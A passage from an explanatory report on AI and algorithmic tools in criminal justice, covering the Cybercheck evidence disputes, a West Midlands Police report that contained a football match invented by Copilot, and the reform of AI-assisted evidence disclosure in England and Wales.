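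The trial judge had also skipped the legal questions she was supposed to answer, concentrating instead on whether Mosher was credible and his report reliable. Ohio's discovery rule covers material that prosecutors possess or that is "reasonably available" to them. If they fail to provide it, the judge can order an inspection, postpone the trial, exclude the evidence or make another suitable order, but must choose the least severe sanction that serves the rule's purpose.

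The Ohio Court of Appeals therefore did not rule that Cybercheck works, or that a maker's secrecy about its method can never justify excluding evidence. Exclusion may still be the right sanction if the company will never release its algorithms, because postponing the trial would then achieve nothing. But the judge first has to decide whether prosecutors were obliged to obtain software that belongs to someone else.

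The prosecutors also had a point about the algorithms. A defence expert might learn more from a list of the routers, the times of contact and the origin of each record than from the code, because an investigator could check those items one by one. But Rankin's lawyers had asked for the sources as well as the code, and a report that only places a profile nearby gives an expert very little to examine.

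### Mosher's credentials and the duplicate reports

The request for Mosher's past cases proved useful. According to Business Insider, one lawyer found that trials in which Mosher claimed to have testified had never happened, and that nobody had performed a claimed university peer review. Ohio judges consider peer review, among other factors, when deciding whether expert evidence is reliable, so a false claim about it could affect whether a jury hears the evidence.

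The duplicate reports came from another murder case in Akron, probably that of Phillip Mendoza. The shooting took place on 2 August 2020, but Cybercheck's first report placed Mendoza at the scene on 20 August, with a claimed accuracy of 93.13%. A later report corrected the date to 2 August. A forensics company reviewing the evidence found the two reports otherwise identical and called it "implausible" that the same routers had picked up the same profile the same number of times, at the same time of day, on two different days.

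A possible innocent explanation is that someone typed 20 instead of 2, in which case the reports match because both describe the same data from 2 August. The original records would settle the question, because each contact with a router should have its own date. Without them, the defence could not tell whether Global Intelligence had corrected a typing error or changed the date to fit the crime.

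Prosecutors eventually withdrew the report, and Mendoza pleaded guilty and received a sentence of 15 to 20.5 years. His lawyers could make the comparison only because they had both versions. If the company had noticed the wrong date before delivering the first report, the lawyers would have received one report with the right date and no sign of a problem.

### What the accuracy figures mean

The chance that the defendant was there depends on how many people the software searched, as well as on its accuracy. A juror who hears "93.13% accurate" will probably take it to mean a 93% chance that the defendant was there, which doesn't follow even if the figure is genuine.

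Suppose Cybercheck does better than in Mendoza's case and is 98.2% accurate, and that this means it wrongly matches 1.8% of people who were not at the scene. Suppose also that the company searches 10,000 profiles, exactly one of which belongs to someone who was there, and that the software never misses that person. It will correctly match one profile and wrongly match about 180 of the other 9,999. Without other evidence to separate them, each match has about a 1 in 181 chance of being right.

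| Accuracy | Expected false matches | Chance that a given match is right |
|---|---|---|
| 93.13% | 687 | 1 in 688 |
| 97.25% | 275 | 1 in 276 |
| 98.2% | 180 | 1 in 181 |

The 97.25% figure comes from a report on Sergio Cerna, a murder suspect in Midland County, Texas, whose device had supposedly been in contact with a wireless printer.

The result is very different when police already have a suspect. If other evidence makes it equally likely that he was or wasn't there, and the company checks only him, a match with the same 1.8% error rate is right about 98% of the time. Black's case is closer to this than to a search of 10,000 profiles. But checking more phone numbers raises the chance of a false match. If police supply five for an innocent man, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is about 9%.

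Cybercheck's percentages are probably not error rates. An error rate describes how often a tool goes wrong over many tests, so it should not change from one suspect's report to the next, but Cybercheck's percentages did. They look more like scores that the software assigned to its own results. To find out whether a score of 93% is accurate, someone would have to collect many reports with that score and check whether about 93% of them were right. The two decimal places don't show that the figures are reliable, since measuring an error rate that precisely would take millions of tests.

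A useful test would not be very hard to run. Volunteers could carry phones while a separate device recorded their movements, and the company could then try to place them without knowing where they had been. Some volunteers should live near the test locations or pass them often, because suspects frequently live near the crime.

The most important number for a court is how often the software places someone at a location when they were elsewhere. If it made no such mistake in 165 tries, the testers could be 95% confident that the rate was below 1.8%. In a search of 10,000 profiles, the rate would have to be around 1 in 10,000 for a match to have even a 50% chance of being right. Showing that the rate was that low would take about 30,000 tries without a mistake.

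### Who found the problems

Some police found errors by doing ordinary detective work. In Aurora, Colorado, Cybercheck identified a homicide suspect in 2022 from a contact with a router, but detectives found that the resident had no such router, which a jury could not have checked in person. Mississippi's Bureau of Investigation used Cybercheck to look for a missing child and found that the information was false. Ohio's Bureau of Criminal Investigation ended a $30,000 contract after receiving email leads that it could not verify, and Yakima County in Washington State also stopped using the tool. The AI Incident Database compiled these episodes from press reports and lists them as allegations, but they are hard to dismiss because several agencies independently described similar failures.

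In court, most of the discoveries depended on defence lawyers requesting records and having someone to examine them. In an Akron robbery case, experts could not verify the email addresses and social media accounts that Cybercheck had tied to Deshawn Coleman and Eric Farrey, and the two men's lawyers found inconsistencies in Mosher's record as a witness. Prosecutors in Akron's Summit County withdrew Cybercheck evidence from four murder cases after such challenges. Texas prosecutors withdrew the report on Cerna mid-hearing and later convicted him on other evidence.

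Withdrawing a report protects the defendant in that case, but the judge then never rules on whether the method is reliable. The next defendant's lawyer has no decision to cite and may not hear about the withdrawal. A lawyer who can't afford an expert would have to persuade a judge to pay for one, which is hard before anyone has found a specific fault in the report.

Black and another Summit County defendant, Salah Mahdi, went to trial without challenging Cybercheck. Black's lawyer on appeal, Alan Medvick, also represented Rankin, whose legal team demanded the software and the data behind its claims. Medvick argued that Black's jury should never have heard Mosher's testimony, but that argument was much harder to win because the defense had not objected at trial.

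## West Midlands Police and the invented football match

In October 2025, police in Birmingham advised against letting Israeli football supporters into a match. Their supporting report mentioned an earlier match that had never taken place. Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant that can search the web, had invented it. The advice concerned public safety, and nobody faced a criminal charge. But official inspectors traced how the invented match got into police intelligence, and they had far better access than the defence lawyers who challenged Cybercheck.

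Sir Andy Cooke was then the Chief Inspector of Constabulary, whose staff inspect police forces in England and Wales. He gave the Home Secretary his preliminary findings in a letter dated 14 January, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026). His team had collected about 200 documents, interviewed 20 people and watched recordings of the main meetings.

### What happened before and after 16 October

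Aston Villa were due to play Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. The police, the city council and others discussed the risks in the council's safety advisory group for the match. West Midlands Police at first planned to admit the away fans. On 1 October, one of its officers met by video with Dutch commanders who had policed Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier, when there was serious disorder. The force changed its mind after that meeting and after reading official Dutch reports.

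Police briefed the advisory group orally on 7 October, and Cooke found that briefing broadly accurate. Two days later the group's chair asked for a clearer rationale for keeping the fans out. A senior officer replied on 10 October with a letter that contained false statements about Amsterdam. On 16 October the group advised that Maccabi's fans should get no tickets.

After heavy public criticism, the group arranged to meet again on 24 October for what its chair called "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue", and the chair asked the police to set out their intelligence in writing. The match against West Ham appeared in that written report, eight days after the group's first decision, so it cannot have caused that decision. The ban stayed in place after the second meeting.

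Other AI output may have reached the group earlier, though. *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by Parliament's Home Affairs Committee published five weeks after Cooke's letter, draws on confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam also came from Copilot. The MPs add that the letter of 10 October contained information from an AI search. They quote the letter's claims that the Dutch deployed 2,000 officers, that "people were thrown into the river", and that the disorder was organised and aimed at Muslim communities, but they don't identify which came from AI. The number of officers probably didn't, because the force's own record of the Dutch briefing has the same figure.

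The invented match played no part in the first decision, but AI-generated claims about Amsterdam may have influenced it. The published evidence does not show how much. Cooke found that the police did not repeat the letter's errors when they briefed the group on 16 October, but he thought the commanders would have had those errors in mind when they recommended the ban.

### Eight inaccuracies

Cooke gave eight examples of inaccurate statements in the written report for 24 October.

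| What the police report claimed | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi's most recent UK match was against West Ham on 9 November 2023 | No such match took place |
| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders gave the figure as 1,200 |
| More than 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli military | The force had run several sources together and stated the result as fact |
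| 500 to 600 fans apparently targeted Muslim communities on purpose | Fans targeted individuals, not residential communities |
| Those fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police described one flag; official reports record three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | Official reports contain one report of an assault on one driver |
| They threw members of the public into a river | A group that was apparently pro-Palestinian threw a Maccabi fan into a canal |
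| Several police officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

He attributed only the first of these to Copilot. The other seven make the Amsterdam disorder sound worse or Maccabi's fans sound more dangerous, and the claim about the river even swaps the victim and the culprits. Ordinary carelessness would probably have produced at least one mistake that made the fans look better.

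The figure of 5,000 officers shows how a person can make an error much like a chatbot's. Dutch commanders told the inspectors that they had mentioned 5,000 officers to West Midlands Police, but when discussing an Israeli national team match in Paris. Craig Guildford, then chief constable, later told MPs that the number was a "professional assumption".

The invented match stands out because the sentence about it makes no claim about how the fans behaved. The obvious next step for anyone who believed it was to call the Metropolitan Police and ask how the match had gone, which would have exposed the mistake. But Cooke found that West Midlands Police had consulted only the Dutch police, and apparently nobody in other places where Maccabi had played more recently.

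Cooke attributed the imbalance to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and read evidence as support for what one already believes. He thought it had affected what the police told the group and how strongly they put it. He found no evidence that antisemitism or political interference had influenced any individual officer. The Home Affairs Committee agreed about confirmation bias but could not rule out that political pressure had played a part in the decision.

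The MPs also found a serious imbalance in what the police emphasised, which correcting all eight statements in the table would not have fixed. The force had intelligence that some people in Birmingham were calling on others to "arm themselves" before the match, but its evidence to the group focused on the danger from Maccabi's fans.

Copilot could easily have reinforced confirmation bias. An officer who asks a chatbot about violence by Maccabi fans will mostly get accounts of such violence, and has less reason to check an answer that fits what they already think. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because neither Cooke nor the MPs published the questions typed into Copilot.

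Some people still think the police reached a defensible conclusion. Hobbs (2026), in *Viewpoint*, an opinion piece for the trade publication Police Oracle, calls the ban harsh but justifiable and cites precedents from other matches. Both Cooke and the MPs accepted that the match carried a high risk. Dutch police confirmed telling the force that they would never want Maccabi to play in Amsterdam again, but said this was because of confrontations involving both Maccabi fans and local people. An accurate report might therefore have led to the same advice. Adarus Black's lawyer faced much the same difficulty on appeal in Ohio.

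### How the report avoided validation

British police usually use three levels of command for a big event. A gold commander sets the strategy, a silver commander turns it into a plan, and bronze commanders each handle one part of the work, such as intelligence. The silver commander prepared the report for 24 October. The bronze commander for intelligence did not help prepare it, and some of the material had never gone through the force's intelligence structure. Cooke concluded that the force had not properly validated everything it relied on.

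British police grade intelligence by how reliable the source is and how the source came to know the information. A Copilot answer fails on the second point because Copilot has not seen or heard anything. To validate the answer, an analyst has to find the page behind it and grade that page, so having a second person read the text is not enough. No genuine fixture record existed for the West Ham match, so an analyst who looked for one would have had good reason to leave the match out.

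The officer who met the Dutch commanders on 1 October took notes by hand, used them to write an email and threw the notes away. Nobody had recorded the meeting, and the people involved gave the inspectors different accounts. Cooke could not establish exactly what the Dutch had said or how the officer had understood it. A source link from the report to that email would not have helped much, because the email was one person's version of the conversation. Cooke also found that officers had written other important records long after the events they described.

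Senior people had several chances to notice the errors. The silver commander had approval for the report from the most senior level of the force. The group's chair had asked for information that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it". But the MPs thought the group had not challenged the police enough, given that the events in Amsterdam were on the public record. Simon Foster, the elected police and crime commissioner, reviewed information about the disorder and raised no concerns about it when he wrote to the MPs on 20 November.

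By then the claims had spread. One officer told the inspectors that the force had based its main media messages on the report. On 21 November an assistant chief constable repeated to Parliament the claim that 500 to 600 Maccabi fans had deliberately targeted Muslim communities.

The errors came to light because someone leaked the report. The Sunday Times obtained a copy, asked the Dutch police about it and published their objections on 23 November. A parliamentary inquiry and a government-commissioned inspection then uncovered the rest. A suspect in an ordinary burglary case is unlikely to get this kind of scrutiny if a similar error appears in the intelligence about him.

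### The chief constable's denials

Over six weeks, Guildford gave three different explanations for the invented match. On 1 December 2025 he told the Home Affairs Committee that it came from "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January he said his force had got to the bottom of it, that the match came from a Google search, and that West Midlands Police did not use AI. He also told Cooke's inspectors that nobody had used AI tools to prepare the report.

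Another person from the force told the inspectors "in clear terms" that the match came from a Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination". On 12 January Guildford wrote to the MPs to correct his evidence and apologise. He said he had learned about the use of Copilot while the force was responding to the inspection, and that he had honestly believed his earlier answers, which were based on advice he had received.

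The MPs accepted that he had not meant to mislead them. They saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that staff had not at first disclosed it to him. But people inside the force knew by 6 January, and the MPs had asked him directly about AI five weeks before that. They accused him of "a remarkable lack of professional curiosity". That seems fair, because although the briefing he had asked for was wrong, he could have asked to see the search itself on a point this specific.

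Even an honest employee might have found his question confusing, because Google now often puts an AI-written summary above its list of links. Someone can truthfully say "I googled it" and still have copied text from a language model. It would have been better to ask where the sentence came from and whether anyone could produce the source page.

### What an audit log would have shown

An audit log records what someone put into a tool, what they asked, what came out, and who changed or approved it. If West Midlands Police had kept one for Copilot, someone could have searched it for "West Ham" on the afternoon of 1 December and corrected the chief constable's evidence the next day. The log would also have shown which Amsterdam claims came from Copilot, and whether the force had them before the decision of 16 October.

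The wording of the questions might have been just as useful. "What happened at the Ajax match?" would likely get a different answer from "What did Maccabi fans do to Muslims in Amsterdam?" A series of questions like the second would be much better evidence of confirmation bias than anything an inspector can infer from the finished report.

But an agency can count only on logs from tools it controls. If the employee used Copilot through a personal account, the force's systems may have recorded only a visit to a website. Even a complete log would show only that Copilot had produced the sentence, not who copied it into the report or whether anyone had checked it first.

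The report needed a source beside each claim. The word "Copilot" next to the West Ham match would probably have prompted somebody to look up the match. Listing sources would also have allowed a check before the meeting, whereas the force would probably have opened a log only after someone complained.

### Investigations and new guidance

The Home Secretary said on 14 January that she had lost confidence in Guildford, and the force admitted "mistakes", according to Al-Monitor's *UK police admit mistakes over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026). Guildford announced his retirement two days later and complained of a "political and media frenzy", according to The Independent's *Retired chief constable referred to watchdog over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban*.

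The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) opened an investigation that month. On 26 August 2026 it announced that it was investigating five people. Guildford, a senior officer and a staff member face possible findings of gross misconduct, and two other senior officers face possible findings of misconduct. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to help keep it out of briefings. Guildford allegedly failed to make sure the report was properly scrutinised. The IOPC has not yet decided whether any of the five has a case to answer.

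In its announcement, the watchdog says the 24 October briefing "underpinned" the ban. That can be true only of the group's second look at the question, because on 16 October the group had already advised against admitting the fans.

The inspectorate published its final report in September 2026, under Cooke's successor, Michelle Skeer. Most of it is about crowd safety, but Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026) lists several recommendations on AI. The report says the College of Policing, which sets professional guidance, should update its advice on managing intelligence to cover AI, and chief constables should apply robust quality checks to any intelligence product or risk assessment made with AI. It also says revised guidance for safety advisory groups, due by the end of 2026, should tell members to declare any use of AI tools and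 have a person verify the output.

If the staff member had followed the declaration rule, the group would have known to ask about the West Ham match. The effect of the verification rule will depend on what forces take "verify" to mean. Senior officers approved the report of 24 October without catching any of its eight errors. To find them, someone had to compare the claims with the Dutch reports or, for the match, with a list of fixtures.

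West Midlands Police says it has since barred AI from similar intelligence work, according to Police Professional. The ban may not change much by itself, because the use of Copilot was already unauthorised when it produced the invented match. Asking for the source of every claim would catch a chatbot's invention even if the person who used it didn't admit doing so, and would also have caught the claim about 5,000 officers.

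## AI in the disclosure of evidence in England and Wales

The Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 governs disclosure in England and Wales. Parliament passed it after several miscarriages of justice in which the defence had not seen material that could have helped. A Code of Practice made under the Act sets out what investigators must do, and the Attorney General, the government's senior law officer, issues guidelines on applying both. In July 2026 the government agreed to amend the Code so that software can do much of the searching and nobody has to look at every item.

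### What the 1996 Act requires

The Home Office's *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* (CP 1601, 2026) sets out the government's decisions and describes the existing system. Under that system, investigators must follow all reasonable lines of inquiry, including those that point away from the suspect. They must record and keep anything relevant, which covers almost everything with some bearing on the offence, the people under investigation or the surrounding circumstances.

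A disclosure officer then examines what the police have kept. The officer uses two schedules to list the "unused material", which is the relevant items that the prosecution doesn't plan to use. The defence normally gets the first, form MG6C, but not the second, MG6D, which is for sensitive items. The officer also points out anything that might help the defence and certifies that the work is complete.

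The prosecutor decides what to hand over, and must disclose any item that could reasonably be thought to weaken the prosecution's case or help the defence's. This duty is wider than the American Brady duty, because the prosecutor doesn't have to ask whether the item would probably have changed the result. It continues as the case develops, and a defence lawyer who thinks something is missing can ask a judge to order its disclosure.

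A schedule is useful to the defence only if its entries are informative. A lawyer can learn almost nothing from "Phone messages, March", but might request the material if the entry read "messages between the complainant and her sister on the night of 9 March". The quality of schedules varies a lot between police forces, and good ones are hard to write in large digital cases.

An average fraud case contains over four million documents, according to the Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*. This figure presumably refers to large frauds. At one document a minute, one person would need about 67,000 hours to read them all, or 40 years of full-time work. Officers also have to write a summary of each file that could be relevant. In 2022/23 they spent an estimated 532,000 hours on disclosure work and case files for cases that prosecutors then decided needed no further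 action.

### How the Serious Fraud Office sorts documents

The Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which investigates and prosecutes the most complex fraud and bribery cases, was using review software well before the current reforms. In its investigation of Rolls-Royce, which ended in a settlement in 2017, it had about 30 million documents and used an AI tool to pick out those that might contain confidential legal advice, which investigators are not supposed to read. In 2018 it announced a new review system that could group documents by subject, remove duplicates and organise timelines.

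Software can also rank documents by how likely they are to be relevant, a method known as technology-assisted review. Lawyers read a batch and mark each document as relevant or not. The software learns which words and other features go with each label, then scores the unread documents. Reviewers read the highest-scoring documents first, and in some systems each new decision updates the ranking. Reviewers stop when relevant documents have become rare, which can leave most of the collection unread.

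The ranking depends heavily on what the first reviewers were looking for. If they marked emails about false invoices, the software will rank other emails about invoices highly, and it may give a low rank to a message showing that the defendant was in hospital that week. A language model can rank documents from written instructions instead of examples, but its results may change with the wording.

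English law already allowed much of this. In 2015 the Court of Appeal accepted in *R v R* that prosecutors with a huge volume of electronic files may use search terms and samples instead of reading everything. The Attorney General's guidelines also allow this, tell investigators to record how they searched, and encourage the defence to propose search terms and lines of inquiry.

The main place to explain the review method is the Disclosure Management Document, in which prosecutors set out how they will handle the material. Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) guidance requires one in every Crown Court case the CPS brings, and the Serious Fraud Office uses them routinely. In a useful one, prosecutors would tell the defence what instructions the software received, where the reviewers stopped and how they checked the documents they left unread.

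### Checking what the software rejected

Suppose an investigation involves 1,000,000 items. The software marks 50,000 as relevant, and reviewers confirm that 40,000 of them are. Its precision, the share of marked items that are relevant, is 40,000 ÷ 50,000, or 80%. Reviewing the 10,000 wrongly marked items wastes time but does little other harm.

Recall, the share of relevant items that the software found, matters more for fairness. To estimate it, someone has to look at the 950,000 items that the software rejected. If a reviewer reads a random sample of 3,000 and finds six relevant ones, the calculation goes like this:

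- Share of rejected items that are relevant: 6 ÷ 3,000 = 0.2%
- Relevant items missed: 0.2% of 950,000 = 1,900
- Recall: 40,000 ÷ (40,000 + 1,900) = about 95%

Six is a small number, so the estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the number of relevant items missed runs from about 700 to 4,100, which puts recall between about 91% and 98%. The estimate also assumes that the reviewer recognised every relevant item in the sample. The check is worth doing in a large case because, at a minute per item, it takes 50 hours, compared with nearly 16,000 hours for reading everything the software rejected.

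Recall is an average over all the relevant items, and most of those in a fraud case will be routine business emails that resemble one another. The one message that would clear the defendant may look nothing like them, so 95% recall doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the software found it.

Suppose 100 of the 1,900 relevant items help the defence, and the software found only 20 of them. Overall recall could still be 95%, because the 80 missed items are a small part of the total. The sample probably wouldn't reveal the problem either, since more than three samples in four would contain none of the 80. If the software rejected the only exculpatory message, the chance of it appearing in the sample would be about 1 in 317.

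Separate searches for each likely defence would help more than a larger random sample. Investigators could also test the software on messages that they know help the defence but that are worded differently from the original instructions, and count how many it finds.

A different calculation applies to entries the software has written, such as rows in a timeline. If 5% of the entries are wrong, the chance that 59 randomly chosen entries are all correct is 0.95^59, or about 4.8%. A checker who compares 59 random entries with the original evidence and finds no errors can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 5%. If the checker finds one error, the sample would need to be 93 entries to support the same claim.

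An error rate below 5% is not a very demanding standard, since a timeline of 1,000 entries could meet it and still contain more than 40 mistakes. The checker also has to choose the entries at random, because the first 59 may all come from one phone with an accurate clock. Neither this check nor source links can reveal omissions.

### The Fisher and Leveson reviews

Jonathan Fisher, a barrister, reviewed the disclosure system for the government and made 45 recommendations in *Disclosure in the Digital Age* (2025). Sir Brian Leveson, a retired senior judge, made ten more in a chapter of his review of the criminal courts, published in February 2026. Both wanted to keep the 1996 Act and make more use of technology within it.

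The government answered both sets on 14 July 2026, eight weeks after the deadline that ministers had set themselves in the Home Office's *Update on the Government Response to Part One of the Independent Review* (2026). It accepted 35 of Fisher's 45, by the count in Police Professional's *Home Office backs AI-assisted disclosure reforms to reduce police bureaucracy* (2026), though several of the acceptances came with large changes. These are the answers that matter most for AI:

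| Proposal | Government's answer |
|---|---|
| A working group on disclosure technology (Fisher 1) | Accepted, as one forum with two groups |
| A protocol on AI for all the agencies involved (Fisher 2) | Accepted |
| No duty to review every item by hand (Fisher 7) | Accepted |
| Software to help write schedules and summaries (Fisher 8, Leveson 84) | Accepted with changes, starting with pilots |
| Schedules built from file data such as dates and senders (Fisher 9) | Accepted |
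| An officer's certificate that the software was set up and used properly (part of Fisher 24) | Not accepted; assurance to come from the whole organisation |
| AI summaries of the initial prosecution case for court staff (Leveson 86) | Accepted; a pilot is under way |
| A right for the defence to propose search terms and see the results (Leveson 87) | Accepted in principle only |

Fisher's recommendation 7 covers three stages: finding relevant material, finding items that may meet the disclosure test, and the prosecutor's own review of those items. At each stage, the amended Code will let people use software without creating an expectation that they read everything. In CP 1601, the Home Office insists that technology is an aid to professional judgment and not a substitute for it. That is true of the items the software selects, but if it rejects an item and nobody samples it, the item is excluded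 without anyone having judged it.

The government's announcement promised "legislating to allow the use of AI". On recommendation 7, CP 1601 commits only to changing the Code, which ministers can do without a new Act, through an order that Parliament approves. *R v R* suggests that the change will clarify the law more than transform it. Its practical effect could still be large, because disclosure officers who were nervous about leaving files unread will have explicit permission to do so.

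Fisher also proposed an Intensive Disclosure Regime for the most serious and complex cases. Prosecutors would give the court full details of how they had configured and used any advanced software. The defence would have to say in writing whether it agreed with the search methods. A judge would settle disputes at a special hearing, including disputes over whether the defence could have access to the software. The government has promised only to explore a pilot, after looking at similar measures already in use at Southwark Crown Court in London.

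One of Fisher's less technical proposals was to let prosecutors give a defendant a copy of material the defendant used to hold, without listing it all. The defendant may be best able to find a helpful message in it. The government rejected the proposal because police are supposed to extract only what they need from a phone, and copying whole devices would add to the backlog.

It did support his idea that police should not need to prepare a full schedule before charge if the suspect is likely to plead guilty. They would write one if the suspect later pleaded not guilty. But a suspect who pleads guilty may never see a list of what the police had, which makes it hard to know whether to change the plea.

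### PoliceAI and the governance forum

PoliceAI, the new national centre for AI in policing, has £75 million of government funding and will test software that summarises digital material. The Home Office wants to extend the tools to all forces in 2027. CP 1601 says they must first prove accurate in real use, and Leveson had also made successful pilots a condition. Because the date was announced before the results, whoever judges the pilots will be under pressure not to fail them.

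These summaries could make schedules much better. A tired officer with 3,000 files to describe will write some poor entries, and software may well do better on average. But the defence often has only the entry. Suppose two men exchange 40 messages about a debt, and in one of them the defendant mentions being on a train to Leeds at the time of the robbery. "Messages about money owed" is an accurate summary of the thread, but it leaves out his alibi. A pilot that only checks whether the summaries are true would not detect the omission. The testers need to read the original files and ask what a defence lawyer would have wanted to know.

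Police and prosecutors already have a joint procedure for using AI in investigations. The government plans to build on it with a protocol that sets expectations for testing, human oversight and record-keeping, so that others can audit the tools. The protocol could require agencies to keep the instructions given to the software and a list of the items it rejected. Without those records, nobody could repeat the search or sample the rejected items after a complaint.

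The governance forum will have two groups. The first, for law enforcement and other operational bodies, will discuss new tools, standards for setting them up and ways to assess their performance. The second will include judges and defence representatives, and the senior judiciary must agree its terms of reference. The forum as a whole is meant to decide how to measure accuracy. If the operational group does most of that work, the defence may only get to comment on measures that police and prosecutors have already chosen. Those measures should include how often a tool misses material that helps the defence, because a tool can have high overall recall and still miss such material often.

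### Defence lawyers' objections

In *Paint by Numbers, Disclosure by Algorithm* (2026), Jake Eddison-Cook, a solicitor at the London firm Peters & Peters, asks what a defence team can demand, and from whom, if it suspects that the prosecution's software missed something. Eddison-Cook points to the two weakest answers in CP 1601. The government refused to make an officer certify the use of software in each case, and it accepted only in principle the defence's right to propose search terms.

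Police and prosecutors had raised understandable concerns about personal certification. An officer who signs a form saying that a complicated product was "correctly configured" may be vouching for something they can't judge. Assurance from the whole organisation is also incomplete, because a tool can pass a national test and then do badly in one case if somebody gives it poor instructions or stops the review too early. A court would learn more from the sampling calculation above than from either kind of assurance. Prosecutors could put the sample size, the number of relevant items in it and the estimated recall in the Disclosure Management Document.

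Police and prosecutors broadly supported Leveson's proposal on search terms but worried about the work and delay it could cause. The government wants defence requests to be necessary and proportionate, with a judge overseeing them, and has left the details to the judges and the committee that writes the court rules. The extra work and delay are a fair concern if a defence team submits 400 terms, but a weak reason to refuse ten. Once the files are in the software, a search takes seconds, though somebody still has to review the results. The defence also knows things that the investigators don't, such as the nickname of the friend the defendant was with.

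Eddison-Cook also worries about what lawyers call equality of arms, meaning that each side should have a fair chance to test the other's case. A small legal aid firm may not have the software, the expertise or the money to examine a prosecution tool. He welcomes the defence's place in the forum but says the plans lack independent technical experts. He considers three ways to provide them:

- A statutory regulator, like the one for forensic science, would be independent but slow to set up.
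- An expert appointed jointly by both sides could examine how prosecutors used a tool in a particular case, at considerable public expense.
- Private companies could start soonest, but some of them sell review software to the agencies they would be checking.

A joint expert seems most useful in a case with millions of documents, where the fee would be small compared with the cost of the review. Appointing one for an ordinary burglary case would make no sense, so a published test of the tool and a simple sample would have to be enough.

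Another objection is that finding a document is different from understanding it. Mondaq's *Disclosure's Black Box*, a legal commentary, argues that some of the worst recent disclosure failures happened because people had the material but did not see why it mattered. It also lists questions for defence lawyers to ask about a tool. Those about instructions, validation tests and audit trails are probably more useful than those about how a company trained its model, which prosecutors may be unable to answer.

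The best argument for using AI to review evidence is the one American prosecutors give, that people were never going to read four million documents. Tim De Meyer, the chief constable who leads on disclosure for the National Police Chiefs' Council, says safe and responsible use of technology could make the system more efficient and effective. The government says defendants will get relevant material sooner and can prepare their cases earlier. Both claims are plausible for large frauds, but the commitment in CP 1601 sets no size threshold below which an officer must read everything.

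### After the change of government

The government that made these promises left office soon afterwards, when Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in the summer of 2026. *What is Before Parliament?* (Ghazi, 2026) reviews which legislation was still due as a result of that change. A sudden reversal is less likely because two of the three ministers who signed the foreword to CP 1601 kept their responsibilities: Sarah Jones for policing and Sarah Sackman for the courts.

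The new government published its response to Leveson's whole review on 12 October 2026. It accepted, at least in principle, the overwhelming majority of his 180 recommendations. The Ministry of Justice's announcement, *Technology to bolster justice for victims as government responds to Leveson* (2026), covers video hearings for people in police custody and new staff to keep Crown Court cases moving, but does not mention disclosure. The omission may mean little, because CP 1601 had already answered Leveson's ten recommendations on disclosure.

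Ministers are also planning a Police Reform Bill. According to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*, the bill will include rules on biometric technology, and a new independent body will be able to pause police use of facial recognition. CP 1601 proposes nothing similar for disclosure software. Its forum can discuss a faulty tool, but the government has not said that the forum could order a force to stop using one.

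MPs will be able to ask about this in the Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026), opened on 25 November, which will examine whether new police technology delivers the benefits that forces expect. The July promises do not change anyone's legal duties. Investigators must follow the existing Code until an amended one takes effect, even if their force is already testing the software.

### The presumption that computers work

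English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. If the defence produces such evidence, the prosecution must prove that the computer was reliable. The rule saves time when nobody seriously doubts a shop's till or a phone company's billing system.

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 previously required anyone relying on a computer record to show that the computer had been operating properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, thought the requirement was burdensome and did little good. Parliament repealed it in 1999, and the older presumption that machines work properly took its place.

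The Post Office was then introducing Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office often blamed the sub-postmasters who ran its branches. Between 1999 and 2015, more than 900 people were prosecuted, most of them by the Post Office itself. In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon contained errors that could create false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in a single judgment in 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in 2024.

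Disclosure failures were also part of the cause, because they kept defendants from evidence they needed to challenge the presumption. A sub-postmaster had to show that Horizon made mistakes, and the best evidence was in records held by Fujitsu and the Post Office. The Court of Appeal found that the Post Office had failed to investigate properly or disclose what it should have.

The rule suits AI even less than it suited Horizon, because proof that a computer was "working properly" would not show that a timeline is accurate or that a search found everything. A language model can run exactly as its makers intended and still invent an event, because it is built to produce plausible text. Review software with 95% recall misses one relevant item in 20 even when it is working normally.

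Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reforming the presumption. Paul Marshall, a barrister who represented some of the sub-postmasters, and several computer scientists have argued that anyone relying on a computer system should first disclose its known faults and how they were managed. This requirement would suit AI tools well if it also covered test results and earlier failures in other cases. Neither CP 1601 nor the ministry's announcement of October 2026 mentions the presumption.

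## AI evidence review in public defence and legal aid

In *Gideon v. Wainwright* (1963), the US Supreme Court held that states must provide a lawyer for anyone facing a serious charge who can't afford one. Some states and counties employ public defenders, while others pay private lawyers by the case or under contract. England and Wales rely mostly on private solicitors and barristers, whom the government pays through legal aid.

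Many American defenders have far too many clients. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025) mention defenders in Utah with as many as 525 misdemeanour cases each, and some in Louisiana with up to 1,000 clients. Even a fairly simple misdemeanour can come with more than three hours of body-camera video, according to a Californian public defender's request to renew its evidence software (Riverside County, *Submittal to the Board of Supervisors*, 2026). At three hours each, a lawyer who took on 525 such cases in a year would need 1,575 hours to watch all the video once, which is more than three-quarters of a full-time year.

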